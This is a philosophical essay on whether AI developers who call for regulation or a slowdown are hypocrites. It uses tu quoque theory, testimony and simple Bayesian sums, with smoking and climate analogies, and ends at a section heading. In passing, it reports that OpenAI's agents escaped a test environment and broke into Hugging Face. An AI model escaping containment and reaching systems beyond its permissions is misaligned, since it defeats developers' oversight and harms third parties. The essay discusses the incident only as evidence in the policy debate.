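# Does Working at an AI Company Undermine an Argument for Regulating AI?

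## What the hypocrisy objection claims

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down, and his competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed. Altman added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* In June, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Yet earlier in September Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies behind the proposal had named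 a forthcoming model that it would delay.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general AI models. When people at such companies, from engineers to chief executives, ask governments to regulate the industry, critics tend to reply that they are building the technology themselves. Vice President JD Vance told them that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. Almost nobody disputes that these people help build AI, but it is much less clear what follows from that, and those who raise the point often draw quite different conclusions.

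### The terms

Logicians call the hypocrisy objection *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too." Someone who makes it replies that a speaker's own conduct does not fit what the speaker recommends. For example, a cyclist tells her brother to wear a helmet, and he answers that she has not worn hers since spring.

*Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency that such a reply can allege. The first is a contradiction between statements. If a man tells one guest that the last bus leaves at ten and another that the buses run all night, at least one of his statements is false. The second is a practical inconsistency, a mismatch between what someone proposes and what he does, as when a man urges his office to recycle but throws his own paper in the general bin. "You build it yourself" alleges a practical inconsistency.

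Aikin adds conditions that a critic must meet before a gap between word and deed counts as hypocrisy. The circumstances must match: a father who sends his small daughter to bed at half past seven and stays up late himself applies no double standard, because small children need more sleep. The conduct must be a habit, so a vegetarian who eats ribs once is weak-willed but may still be sincere. And word and deed must be close together in time, since people change their minds. This last condition complicates the objection in the AI case. The September releases came before Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that only in the last few months had he come to think that the risks called for even more prudence, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. A critic can answer that he was already worried in January, when, as Axios' *Behind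 the Curtain* (2026) reported, he warned that superhuman AI could do civilization-scale damage unless people intervened quickly.

Philosophers disagree about when a mismatch between what someone tells others to do and what that person does counts as hypocrisy. O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, use a minimal definition on which the mismatch is enough. Most accounts require more. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two traditions, one treating hypocrisy as pretence and the other as exception-seeking. For example, a man who campaigns for a ban on garden hoses during a drought is pretending if he secretly waters his roses after dark, but exempting himself if he waters them openly at noon and says they can't wait. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, propose a broader account, on which hypocrites are people who have undermined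 their own claim to moral authority, which they can do in more than one way.

The choice between these accounts matters for Amodei because he doesn't hide that he is building AI. He described Anthropic's approach as "a middle way" between leaving the technology to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. A critic who understands hypocrisy as pretence would have to find something he conceals, while one who understands it as exception-seeking would ask whether he wants others to accept a restraint that he would not accept for Anthropic.

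How much this matters to a listener depends partly on whether the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Testimony is a claim that the listener accepts because of who makes it. *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Lipton, 1998) gives the example of your own birthday, which you can know only with other people's help. An argument lays out reasons that the listener can check. The case for regulating AI includes both. Outsiders can examine public accounts of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But most readers have only Anthropic's word that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, a figure repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) centers on when someone's word alone is enough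 to justify a belief, given that speakers are sometimes wrong or insincere.

Standing is the moral entitlement to blame others or make demands of them. A colleague who turns up late every morning may be right that you were late today but lack the standing to tell you off. Cohen (2007), writing about who can condemn terrorism, distinguished two ways to attack a critic's standing, which he called "Look who's talking!" and "You're involved in it yourself". The first applies to the late colleague. The second applies to a colleague who gave you the wrong time for a meeting and then scolds you for missing the start, even if she is never late herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on blame distinguishes these as hypocrisy and complicity. People who build AI systems while condemning the race to build them are open to both retorts.

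Their usual defence appeals to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. At a football ground, for example, everyone could see the match sitting down, but once the front rows stand, anyone behind them who stays seated sees only backs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the best-known model of this kind, the prisoner's dilemma, to the AI companies. In this model, each of two parties does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

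Suspicious listeners also explain a company's call for rules as regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. For example, a town's established restaurants might help write the permit rules for food trucks, and the permits end up very expensive. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes the editors of *National Review* as saying that they "remain suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", because Amodei and Altman are at the top of the industry and would gain if government entrenched them there.

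### Five conclusions from one fact

From "you build it yourself" a critic may want to conclude any of the following:

1. The argument is false.
2. Nobody could follow the proposal in practice.
3. The speaker does not mean it.
4. The speaker may not demand it.
5. The speaker must stop first.

O'Brien and Whelan take calling someone a hypocrite to mean "you cannot say it" or "you have a defective character", neither of which amounts to "you are wrong". But they think people are prone to hear it that way, and they suggest some possible reasons. Listeners may treat deeds as the better guide to what someone believes. They may take the speaker's failure to do something as a sign that it can't be done. Or the mistake may be convenient, because it lets people dismiss criticism of themselves.

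The conclusion that the argument is false follows the textbook pattern of tu quoque, which Aikin sets out in three steps: someone recommends a plan on the basis of some claim; that person does not follow the plan; therefore the claim is false or the plan is not worth following. The evidence that bears most directly on the claim concerns AI systems and laws, such as how often models escape the environments built to contain them, whether safeguards are improving as fast as capabilities, and whether a licensing regime would catch the dangerous cases and at what cost. Someone with no stake in the industry could gather all of this evidence. Where a premise rests on a company's word about its own unpublished work, the company's honesty also matters, so the critic needs evidence about the speaker as well.

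A proposal is practicable if people in ordinary circumstances can actually follow it. In Aikin's reconstruction, someone who believes in a plan has a motive to follow it. If that person also has the means, faces the circumstances the plan is meant for, and still regularly fails to follow it, then perhaps the plan is too demanding. And it makes no sense to say that people ought to do what they can't. The relevant evidence is what happens when somebody tries. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, The Indian Express reported, and Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward) for several weeks. Both interruptions were too short to be much of a guide to a slowdown lasting years. A critic would also need to know whether inspectors could detect a company that cheated. The matching condition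 applies here too, because slowing down alone is different from slowing down under a law that binds every rival.

Sincerity, in the sense relevant to the third conclusion, means believing what one asserts and wanting what one asks for. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence is conduct, especially conduct that requires a sacrifice: which bills a company supports once they have text and a number, what its lobbyists ask legislators to remove, and whether a delay comes with a date. An apparent sacrifice can be smaller than it looks. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year, calling a listing ill-advised given the concerns about AI safety. But OpenAI's finance chief had told employees only a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, International Business Times noted, so Altman may have given up very little.

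A profit motive also doesn't show whether a speaker is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing its own sale of shares. Someone can believe the warnings about AI and also draft a rule that happens to suit their company, so the charge of regulatory capture needs separate evidence about who would bear the cost of a particular rule. TechRadar raised the possibility that rules designed with the biggest labs could disadvantage smaller competitors.

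The claim that the speaker may not demand regulation is a moral claim, and facts alone won't decide it. The answer depends partly on whether the speaker breaks the norm he holds others to and how far he helped create the situation he deplores. It also depends on a theory of standing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several. Fritz and Miller hold that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame others for breaking the norm they break themselves. Herstein holds that a hypocrite's demand is valid but that its target may set it aside without weighing its merits, though any reasons the target had before the demand remain. Other philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose any such standing.

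Most of this literature is about blame, and how far it applies to anything else is an open question. An executive who scolds a rival for racing is blaming the rival, but one who tells a legislator that the whole industry needs a rule, including his own company, may not be blaming anyone. Karpf asks a different question: who should set the pace? Someone could accept that Amodei is fully entitled to ask for limits and still think he shouldn't be the one to decide what they are.

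The remaining conclusion is that the speaker should stop first. This is called unilateral abstention, which means stopping or slowing one's own work without any assurance that others will do so. Much of the relevant evidence concerns how others would respond. If Anthropic stopped training new models, OpenAI might slow down, or it might hire Anthropic's researchers and take its customers. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work, is an empirical matter and hard to measure. The question is also moral, since some people think that one should keep out of a grave wrong even if keeping out changes nothing. A critic can accept this conclusion and reject the other four, holding that the danger is real, the rule is workable, and Amodei is sincere and has the right to speak, but that he should still shut down his training runs immediately.

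### Who is asking, and for what

An engineer, a chief executive and a company have very different powers. An engineer doesn't set release dates, but she can argue internally, sign a letter, or resign, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did shortly before Amodei's essay. A chief executive can order a pause, and Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. The company owns the models, pays the lobbyists and issues positions in its own name, as Anthropic did when one of its cofounders wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It is unclear what it would mean for a company to believe such a statement in the way a person does, so a critic who doubts a company's sincerity can examine little besides its spending and its record on particular bills.

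The requests vary just as widely. One is for a rule that binds everyone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing this way, as control over when AIs above a specified level of capability get developed within a jurisdiction. Another is for tools that would make a slowdown possible. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance means of pacing AI development. The letter, which thezvi quoted and endorsed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, presents this as preparation for future coordination and does not call for a change of pace now. The third possible request is for an immediate halt.

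The charge of inconsistency is easiest to make against a chief executive who demands an immediate halt but keeps training models, because he could stop his own company's training now. It is hardest to make against an engineer who trains models and wants governments to develop the tools for a slowdown, because she is not asking anyone to stop training. A critic who still objects to her is probably objecting to complicity rather than inconsistency.

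A company that asks for a binding rule falls somewhere between these two, and where it falls depends largely on what the rule requires. People who favour a higher tax don't usually pay the extra amount before it becomes law, and few people expect them to. But some rules are easy to follow before they exist. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have access close to that of employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them without waiting for legislation. A limit on when companies may release new models is harder to adopt early, because a company that adopts it alone gives its rivals a lead.

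The speakers sometimes mix their requests. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed the July letter, which asks for tools, and also said that the industry must coordinate to slow down. The executives' phrase, "pacing the frontier", is even vaguer. As TechRadar observed, it can mean almost anything until somebody gives it a timetable, so critics need to establish what rule Amodei or Altman has set for himself before they can show that he is breaking it.

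## The father who smokes: whether inconsistency counts against the truth of an argument

A father tells his son not to smoke, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son answers that his father smokes too and has no right to lecture him. Aikin uses this exchange to distinguish a bad argument based on the father's smoking from a more respectable one based on the same fact.

### The textbook form

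On the textbook reading, the son reasons that since his father doesn't follow his own advice, either smoking is harmless or the advice isn't worth taking. This reasoning fails because the father's habit doesn't change what smoke does to lungs. Suppose the son's aunt, who has never smoked, gives him the same advice. If the father's smoking could make the advice false, it would be false when he gave it and true when she did, even though the effects of smoking hadn't changed.

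*Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper, gives two reasons why arguments of this kind fail. Someone who reasons this way confuses the truth of a statement with facts about the person who makes it. He also tries to derive a norm from a fact, and the father can reply that his own smoking is wrong too. The paper allows an exception for claims about people in general, because the speaker may be a counterexample. If an executive said that no responsible person would train a frontier model, and then trained one, his conduct would bear on the claim, because either he is irresponsible or the claim is false.

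Spotting the fallacy doesn't show that the father is right. Suppose someone believes lying is always wrong but once lied to a killer about where his intended victim was. A listener concludes from the lie that the principle is mistaken. Many people would agree, but the lie is a bad reason to think so. Likewise, an opponent's use of a tu quoque is no evidence that regulating AI is a good idea.

Perhaps few people reason in the textbook way. The son never says that smoking is harmless, and JD Vance's remark about Frankenstein was hardly an argument that Frankenstein was safe. Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, thought real examples of such simple reasoning were unlikely to turn up. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further, arguing that a mistake logicians invent to fit a textbook's theory isn't a fallacy, because a fallacy has to occur with some frequency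 in real arguments.

Still, people can dismiss a claim without drawing the bad inference. Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* describes a 2007 study in which the psychologists David Rapp and Panayiota Kendeou had students read 24 stories about a character who at first seemed lazy or sloppy and later acted quite differently. Fewer than half of the students revised their view of the character. The study tested impressions of people, not belief in what they say, so it supports the point only indirectly. But it would explain how someone who has decided Amodei is a hypocrite might stop taking in anything else about him, including his evidence.

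### What the son can reasonably conclude

Govier could see that the textbook argument was worthless but still felt that the critics had a point, and this puzzled her. She described a "gut reaction", at times close to rage, to people who don't follow their own directives. In 1978 outdoor workers in Calgary struck for seven weeks and settled for a rise of about 8%, after the city's aldermen told them that wages had to stay low to control inflation. A year later the same aldermen voted themselves a 48% rise. The workers were furious. Govier doesn't think they had concluded that inflation was unimportant, but they found it hard to accept the principle of wage restraint from those aldermen.

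Govier proposed a better reconstruction of such critics' reasoning. The speaker doesn't follow his principle, so he doesn't take it seriously, so others needn't take his advocacy of it seriously. The critics conclude that he currently gives people no reason to follow the principle. Govier admitted that none of these steps is airtight, and that the step from his lack of seriousness to everyone else's seems to depend on assumptions about trust. Even so, the conclusion is modest, because the workers could still find good reasons for wage restraint in an economics textbook.

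Aikin's repaired argument builds on Govier's. Applied to the father, it goes:

1. He proposes that his son not smoke, on the basis that smoking is unhealthy and addictive.
2. He smokes.
3. So he is insincere about the proposal, or about the basis for it, or both.
4. Nobody is an authority on a matter without being sincere about it.
5. So he is not an authority on whether to smoke.

The step from 2 to 3 relies on the idea that people's actions reveal more than their words. Aikin's conditions of matching circumstances, regular conduct and closeness in time are meant to prevent us from applying that step to the wrong people. He also requires that the conduct be the speaker's own mature choice. An atheist who served as an altar boy thirty years ago, for example, was probably doing what his parents wanted.

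The father fares badly on all of these. His lungs are like his son's, he smokes every day, and he may have a cigarette in his hand while he talks. Yet it would be odd to call him insincere, since he may wish he had never started. Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, considers someone who is still addicted and argues against the behaviour that led to the addiction. Such a person is weak-willed rather than hypocritical, and Matthews thinks the addiction adds to his authority on the subject. The actor Yul Brynner recorded an advertisement urging people not to smoke, which broadcasters showed after he died of lung cancer in 1985, and his smoking was the reason to listen to him. Aikin points out that the father's smoking even supports part of what he said, because a man who believes that cigarettes are killing him and smokes anyway is good evidence that they are addictive.

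In Aikin's account, hypocrisy also involves some pretence, so a hypocrite must present himself as a model of what he recommends. A father who says "don't end up like me" does the opposite, so he is not a hypocrite on this account. The son would have a much better case for calling him one if the father claimed to have given up years ago but still smoked in secret.

This limit separates speakers in the AI debate whom critics often treat alike. An engineer who says she is part of the problem and wants the government to step in resembles the father who admits his habit. Amodei calls Anthropic's approach a middle way, which presents the company as something of an example, so a gap between its conduct and his advice would count against him more. He also lacks the father's excuse of addiction. His explanation is competition, and a listener has to decide whether that is good enough.

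On Matthews' account, the objector has to give the speaker a chance to explain the inconsistency. The objection succeeds only if the speaker fails to do so and no innocent explanation is available, such as having forgotten what he said last year. How much he has to explain also depends on exactly what he is recommending. A mother who drinks wine and forbids her teenage son to drink has nothing to explain if her principle is that teenagers shouldn't drink. Similarly, an AI researcher has a lot to explain if he believes that nobody should build frontier models, but less if he believes that companies should build them only under licence.

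Many people hear these arguments second-hand, a case Aikin also addresses. Suppose a senator argues for a licensing law and cites Amodei. If Amodei is insincere, the senator loses whatever support his name gave her argument, but she keeps any evidence she gathered herself. Critics sometimes cite failings of another kind, as when people dismissed William Bennett, the American champion of virtue, because he gambled. Aikin thinks this can work only if the failing belongs to the same area as the advice, and he doubts that Bennett's poker had much to do with honesty or loyalty. By this test, critics of an AI executive's warnings could cite his record of keeping safety promises but not his divorce.

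### If positions were reversed

A critic who can't point to an actual inconsistency sometimes alleges a hypothetical one. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, call this the subjunctive tu quoque. The critic usually claims that the arguer would say something different if they were in another position.

In one of their examples, a critic tells an opponent of the death penalty that he would change his mind if someone murdered his child. Perhaps he would, but grief distorts people's sense of proportionate punishment, so the prediction is irrelevant to what the punishment should be. Now suppose a Tennessee Titans fan denies that his team plays dirty, and a critic replies that he would see the fouls if he supported another team. That prediction is relevant, because fans are poor judges of their own side. In a 1954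 study, Dartmouth and Princeton supporters described the same football game, and each group saw it in a way that favoured its own team. The relevance of such a prediction therefore depends on whether the imagined change would improve the person's judgement or make it worse. Even in the football case, discounting the fan's opinion doesn't settle whether the Titans play dirty, so the critic still has to watch the game.

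The subjunctive form can also expose a double standard. Some politicians who had divorced several times opposed gay marriage in the name of traditional marriage. Anderson and colleagues argue that if the law had enforced traditional norms evenly, these men would have had to stay with their first wives, and their movement would have ended quickly. Someone could similarly ask Amodei or Sam Altman whether he would still support a proposed rule if his company were in third place, or if the rule had blocked its last release. If not, something other than safety is probably motivating his support.

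Nobody knows the answer, and Amodei can deny the prediction. In a published reply to the paper, Christoph Lumer pointed out that the person being criticised usually has better access to his own mind than the critic does. He also thought the test of better judgement was hard to apply. The paper treats emotional involvement as an obstacle in the death penalty case, but requires empathy with the pupils in a case about harsh school discipline. One can't show that people in one position judge more reliably unless one already knows which judgements are correct. Lumer would therefore treat the subjunctive tu quoque as an invitation to reconsider a hasty judgement.

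His doubts seem right in the case of AI companies. An engineer who gives up her shares may judge the dangers more fairly, but if she also gives up her job, she no longer sees the systems she is judging. It isn't obvious whether an outsider with no stake or an insider with no shares would judge better, and few people are insiders with no shares.

### Hypocrisy as evidence about an argument

Suppose the father, who so far has only given advice, hands his son a summary of the medical research. The son no longer needs to take his father's word, and Aikin concedes that if a critic can't fault the argument itself, attacking the arguer is superfluous. Such attacks also do harm, because people who expect to suffer socially for their views may stop offering them.

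But Aikin still considers hypocrisy relevant, calling it "meta evidence" about the argument. An insincere or incompetent speaker is more likely to cherry-pick evidence or skip the standard objections, and listeners who don't know the subject will have trouble noticing. It is fair to ask why the speaker doesn't act on the argument if it is so good.

How much weight a speaker's inconsistency deserves depends on how well the listener can check the argument. A man deep in debt tells a friend that borrowing £1,000 at 20% a year will cost her £200 in interest over the first year. She can do the multiplication herself, and once she has, his debts give her no further evidence about whether the figure is right.

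Most arguments are harder to check than that, and omissions are the hardest flaw to find. A father could cite five genuine studies and leave out twenty others, and his son could read all five without finding an error. The son needs somebody who disagrees with his father and knows the literature. The AI debate has a fair number of such people, since many companies and politicians oppose regulation and have good reason to look for whatever its supporters left out. Aikin's meta evidence should therefore count most when an argument is new and technical and no well-informed opponent has examined it yet, and less once the argument has survived several years of scrutiny from opponents.

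Hypocrisy also doesn't show in which direction someone has slanted the evidence, even if it suggests that they have. Aikin doesn't discuss this difficulty. A smoker has a motive to play down the dangers of smoking, so if the father has been selective, the truth is probably worse than he says. An AI company has a motive to understate the dangers of AI, because they could lead to restrictions, and a motive to overstate them, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. A listener who knows only that the company is building what it warns against can't tell whether to adjust its claims up or down.

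### How much a warning is worth

When a listener can't check a claim herself, she has to decide how far to trust the speaker. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that facts about a speaker can strengthen or destroy a listener's justification for believing him. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear someone describing the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe him. You lose that reason if you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Discovering that a speaker is a hypocrite can also reduce your justification for believing him, though usually by less.

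We can put rough numbers on the difference. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner note that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments do not address the reliability of the source, and that a Bayesian approach can capture important aspects of it. A Bayesian listener asks how much more likely she would be to hear a warning if the danger were real than if it weren't, and adjusts her belief accordingly.

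The following figures are illustrative. A listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that some AI danger is real. Sincere insiders warn of it 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, since even honest people make mistakes. Insincere insiders warn of it half the time, whether or not it is real. The listener then hears a warning from an insider she is 90% sure is sincere.

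- If the danger is real, the chance of hearing the warning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.
- If it isn't, the chance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23.
- Her belief after the warning is 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.23), or 77%.

Now she learns that the speaker is building the systems he warned about, and her confidence in his sincerity drops to 50%. The two chances become 0.65 and 0.35, and her belief in the danger falls to 65%, which is still higher than the 50% she started with. If she became certain that he was insincere, her belief would return to 50%. Scientific American describes this limiting case well: the charge of hypocrisy nullifies the father's position, almost as if he had never spoken. That still gives his son no reason to think smoking is safe.

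The result doesn't depend on insincere people warning exactly half the time. They might warn 90% of the time because warnings attract investors. As long as they warn equally often whether or not the danger is real, hearing a warning can't lower a listener's belief in the danger.

A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger. A company might fit this description if it kept quiet about real dangers, because the government might shut it down, and talked freely about imaginary ones, because they made its products sound impressive. Suppose such speakers warn with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't. A listener who is 50% confident that the speaker is sincere, rather than one of these, would still become slightly more confident in the danger, at 55%. The warning would make her less worried than before only if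 her confidence in his sincerity fell below 40%, and at 20% her belief in the danger would drop to 40%. So a critic who wants to treat warnings from AI companies as evidence of safety has to show that the companies hide real dangers, not only that they exaggerate.

These sums use the speaker's conduct only to judge his sincerity, but it may also be direct evidence about the danger. People who have seen the unreleased systems still work on them, which suggests that the systems may not be very dangerous. This evidence could push belief below 50% even if the speaker were perfectly ordinary. But to cancel out the 65%, the conduct would have to be almost twice as likely if the danger is unreal as if it is real. The father's smoking falls well short of that, because addicts smoke whatever they believe about cigarettes. If salaries and competition would keep most AI researchers in their jobs either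 way, their staying is only weak evidence about the danger.

The number of speakers also matters. Two independent warnings from people the listener only half trusts would bring her back to about 78%, slightly above the level that one highly trusted speaker produced. Critics of the open letter on pacing could reply that its signatories are far from independent, because many share an employer and therefore the same information and financial interest. The letter should count for more than one signature, but for much less than 1,224 times as much.

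### Sorting the premises of the case for regulation

The table takes six common premises of the case for regulating frontier AI and separates what outsiders can check from what they can't.

| Premise | What outsiders can check | What rests on insiders' word |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes escape the limits their developers set | Public accounts of the July break-in at Hugging Face | Incidents that never affected anyone outside the company |
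| Capabilities are growing quickly | Tests of released models | The abilities of unreleased models |
| AI is speeding up the development of AI | Very little | Anthropic's figure of 80% of its code |
| Safeguards are not keeping up | Attempts to defeat the safeguards on released models | Internal safety tests |
| Competition discourages companies from slowing down alone | Release dates and public statements | What executives would do if their rivals held back |
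| A particular rule would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost | The text of the rule and experience with licensing elsewhere | The companies' estimates of their own costs |

The division isn't exact. A company whose agents break into another company probably holds many of the relevant records, so even a public account of the incident may rely partly on that company. An insider's report is also separate from any conclusion drawn from it. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's 80% figure, but they can point out that code is only part of AI research and that the remaining 20% might include the difficult parts.

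The hypocrisy objection has no force against the claims in the middle column. Even if Amodei believed nothing in his essay, the break-in at Hugging Face would still have happened. The objection has some force against the claims in the right-hand column, because there the listener relies on someone's sincerity. But insiders also have an advantage there. Goldman notes that a juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was present and how good his eyesight is. Almost nobody was present, in this sense, except the people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

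The insiders have less to offer on the final premise. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on licensing, just as, in Matthews' example, being a dentist doesn't make someone an expert on climate change. A listener who defers to Amodei about what Anthropic's unreleased models can do has no particular reason to defer to him about which law would contain them.

Crossing out the right-hand column shows how much the case depends on trust. What remains is that AI systems have already broken out of a test environment and into another company, that outsiders can measure the abilities of released models, and that the companies are visibly racing. That seems enough to support a duty to report serious incidents, and perhaps a requirement to test models before release, but it gives much weaker support to slowing down now. Amodei's change of mind was recent, and some of what prompted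 it may be visible only from inside his company.

When a conclusion needs both kinds of premise, doubt about the speaker lowers confidence in the whole argument. Suppose, again for illustration, that a listener has checked one premise and is 90% sure of it, takes an unrelated one on an insider's word, and needs both to be true. If her confidence in the second falls from 77% to 65%, her confidence that both are true falls from about 69% to 59%. She may still favour the rule, depending on how burdensome it would be and how bad the danger would be.

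She could also ask for a way to check the second premise herself. Amodei has called for outside evaluators, who could test claims that now depend on the companies' word. Someone who thinks his word is worthless has more reason to want these evaluators than someone who trusts him, provided the evaluators don't depend on Anthropic for their income.

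## Climate campaigners who fly: practicability and credibility

Climate advice differs from advice to quit smoking, which a son can follow whether or not his father does. Someone who follows climate advice alone changes almost nothing and may give up a great deal. Critics can therefore accept everything a campaigner says about the danger and still object that nobody could live as he recommends.

Al Gore has faced this objection since at least 1993, when he was US vice president and the radio host Rush Limbaugh accused him of hypocrisy about his own consumption (Beck, 2023, *Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity*). After Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, critics scrutinized his household energy use and his flights. The activist Bill McKibben reported that hired photographers had stalked him and published pictures of him with plastic bags from a shopping trip.

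Beck distinguishes two kinds of denial in such attacks. Some critics conclude that climate change can't be very bad if activists live like this, which is the textbook fallacy again. Others accept the science but say the activists' habits show that they don't believe their own remedies will help. Beck thinks this second kind of denial, which targets the remedy, is becoming more common.

### The argument from practicability

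In 2005 the conservative writer Peter Schweizer asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they didn't work for the liberals who wrote them. Aikin sets out the reasoning behind this question. With Gore as the example, it goes:

1. Gore proposes that people cut their carbon emissions, because global warming is serious.
2. If he proposes this, he thinks that he should do it too, in the circumstances the advice is meant for or in similar ones.
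3. If he thinks he should do it, he regularly will, unless something defeats his intention.
4. Only three things could defeat it: he lacks the means, his circumstances are different, or the advice is impracticable.
5. He has the means, and his circumstances are the relevant ones.
6. He regularly flies.
7. So the advice is impracticable.
8. Nobody should follow impracticable advice.
9. So nobody should follow Gore's.

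Gore is a good subject for this argument by elimination. He is rich, well informed and aware that people are watching him, so if anyone could manage without planes, he could.

The list in step 4 looks too short, though. Aikin treats a single lapse as weakness of will and regular failure as something more telling, but people can be weak-willed for decades. Plenty of people think they should exercise and have the time, yet don't do it for years, and nobody concludes that exercise is impossible. The list also leaves out the possibility that Gore is insincere, but a critic who believes that can't use this argument, because Gore's flying would then show only that he never intended to stop.

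The second half of step 5 fails when the advice is for everyone to change together. Gore argued that society should change how it produces and uses energy, which would require governments and industry to change as well as travellers. This advice is meant for circumstances in which other people are changing too, and Gore has never been in them. Similarly, someone who campaigns to abolish daylight saving time still puts her clock forward in March so that she isn't late for work, and her doing so is no evidence that abolition is impracticable.

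Gore would be easier to criticise if he had told each member of his audience to stop flying now, whatever anyone else did. His circumstances would then match theirs, apart from his greater wealth. Many campaigners give both kinds of advice in the same speech, so a critic has to say which kind the campaigner isn't following.

### The train robbery

Aikin compares Gore to a passenger on a train that is being robbed. The passengers could overpower the robber if they all rushed him, but if only one or two did, he would shoot them. A passenger who whispers that everyone should rush the robber is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat until the others are ready.

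In the same way, Aikin argues, people who cut their emissions alone make excessive sacrifices, whereas people who changed together, with new technology and laws, could keep a reasonably good standard of living. The comparison excuses people only from sacrifices that are excessive for one person, such as getting shot. Taking a scheduled flight instead of a private jet is not an excessive sacrifice, and Scientific American described Gore as a regular user of private jets. Every flight also adds to the emissions that Gore wants to reduce, whereas the passenger who stays in his seat does nothing to help the robber.

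The passenger's whispering looks insincere if the others rush the robber and he stays where he is. Supporters of collective action often can't prove in advance that they would join in, but they can make it more likely to happen, for example by voting for it, paying for it or agreeing to a signal.

### When judo becomes an excuse

Aikin thinks Gore can use the criticism of his flights to support his own argument. If someone with Gore's means and motives still can't avoid a large carbon footprint, then governments and industry have done little to make a smaller one possible, which was Gore's complaint in the first place. Aikin suggests that Gore should thank his critics for raising the issue, and calls this reply "tu quoque judo" because it turns the critics' attack against them.

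The critic and Gore now agree that it is very hard to live a low-carbon life in the United States. The critic concludes that people should stop asking others to do it, while Gore concludes that the country should make it easier. Gore's flying doesn't support either conclusion over the other. He needs other evidence that his remedy would work, such as how people travel where trains are fast and cheap.

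The linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky gave a similar reply when Schweizer found that he had investments in oil companies, military contractors and drug companies, asking, "Should I live in a cabin in Montana?" Schweizer called this a rhetorical dodge. Aikin is more sympathetic, since it may be impossible to live in a rich country without some complicity in its injustices, and those injustices would still deserve criticism. But Chomsky could presumably have done something less drastic than move to a cabin, such as look for a fund that left out arms manufacturers.

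Using a charge of hypocrisy as evidence for the campaigner's cause can become an excuse. If Gore flies, his supporters say this shows how badly the system needs changing. If he had stopped flying, they might have said this showed change was possible. Either point could be fair, but the same people can't use both to support the claim that the system traps everyone.

For illustration, suppose a listener is 60% confident that American life makes it extremely hard to cut one's emissions. She thinks a sincere campaigner with Gore's money would keep flying with probability 90% if that is true and 50% if it isn't. When she learns that he flies, her confidence rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20), or 73%. If she had learned that he had given up flying, it would have fallen to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or 23%. Judo gives her evidence for the claim only because learning that he had given up flying would have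 counted against it. If she thinks Gore would keep flying with probability 90% whether or not the claim is true, because he likes flying, then his flights give her no evidence for it.

The obstacle also has to explain the particular conduct. A lack of fast trains might explain why Gore flies, but it wouldn't explain why he flies privately, or why anyone would live in an unusually large house. Scientific American gives a clear case where judo fails altogether. Eliot Spitzer prosecuted prostitution rings as attorney general of New York and was later found to be a regular client of one. A lack of alternatives didn't force him to do it, and his visits didn't support his official position.

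AI companies can also turn a charge of hypocrisy into an argument for regulation. If competition pushes Anthropic to release models faster than Dario Amodei thinks is wise, then each release illustrates why he wants a rule that binds his rivals. But competition may not explain all of Anthropic's choices. It might well explain a release date, but it would be a poor explanation if Anthropic broke its promise to admit outside evaluators, since OpenAI has made the same promise. Amodei could make the defence more credible by naming in advance some things that competition would not excuse.

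### Does a big electricity bill make a climate scientist less persuasive?

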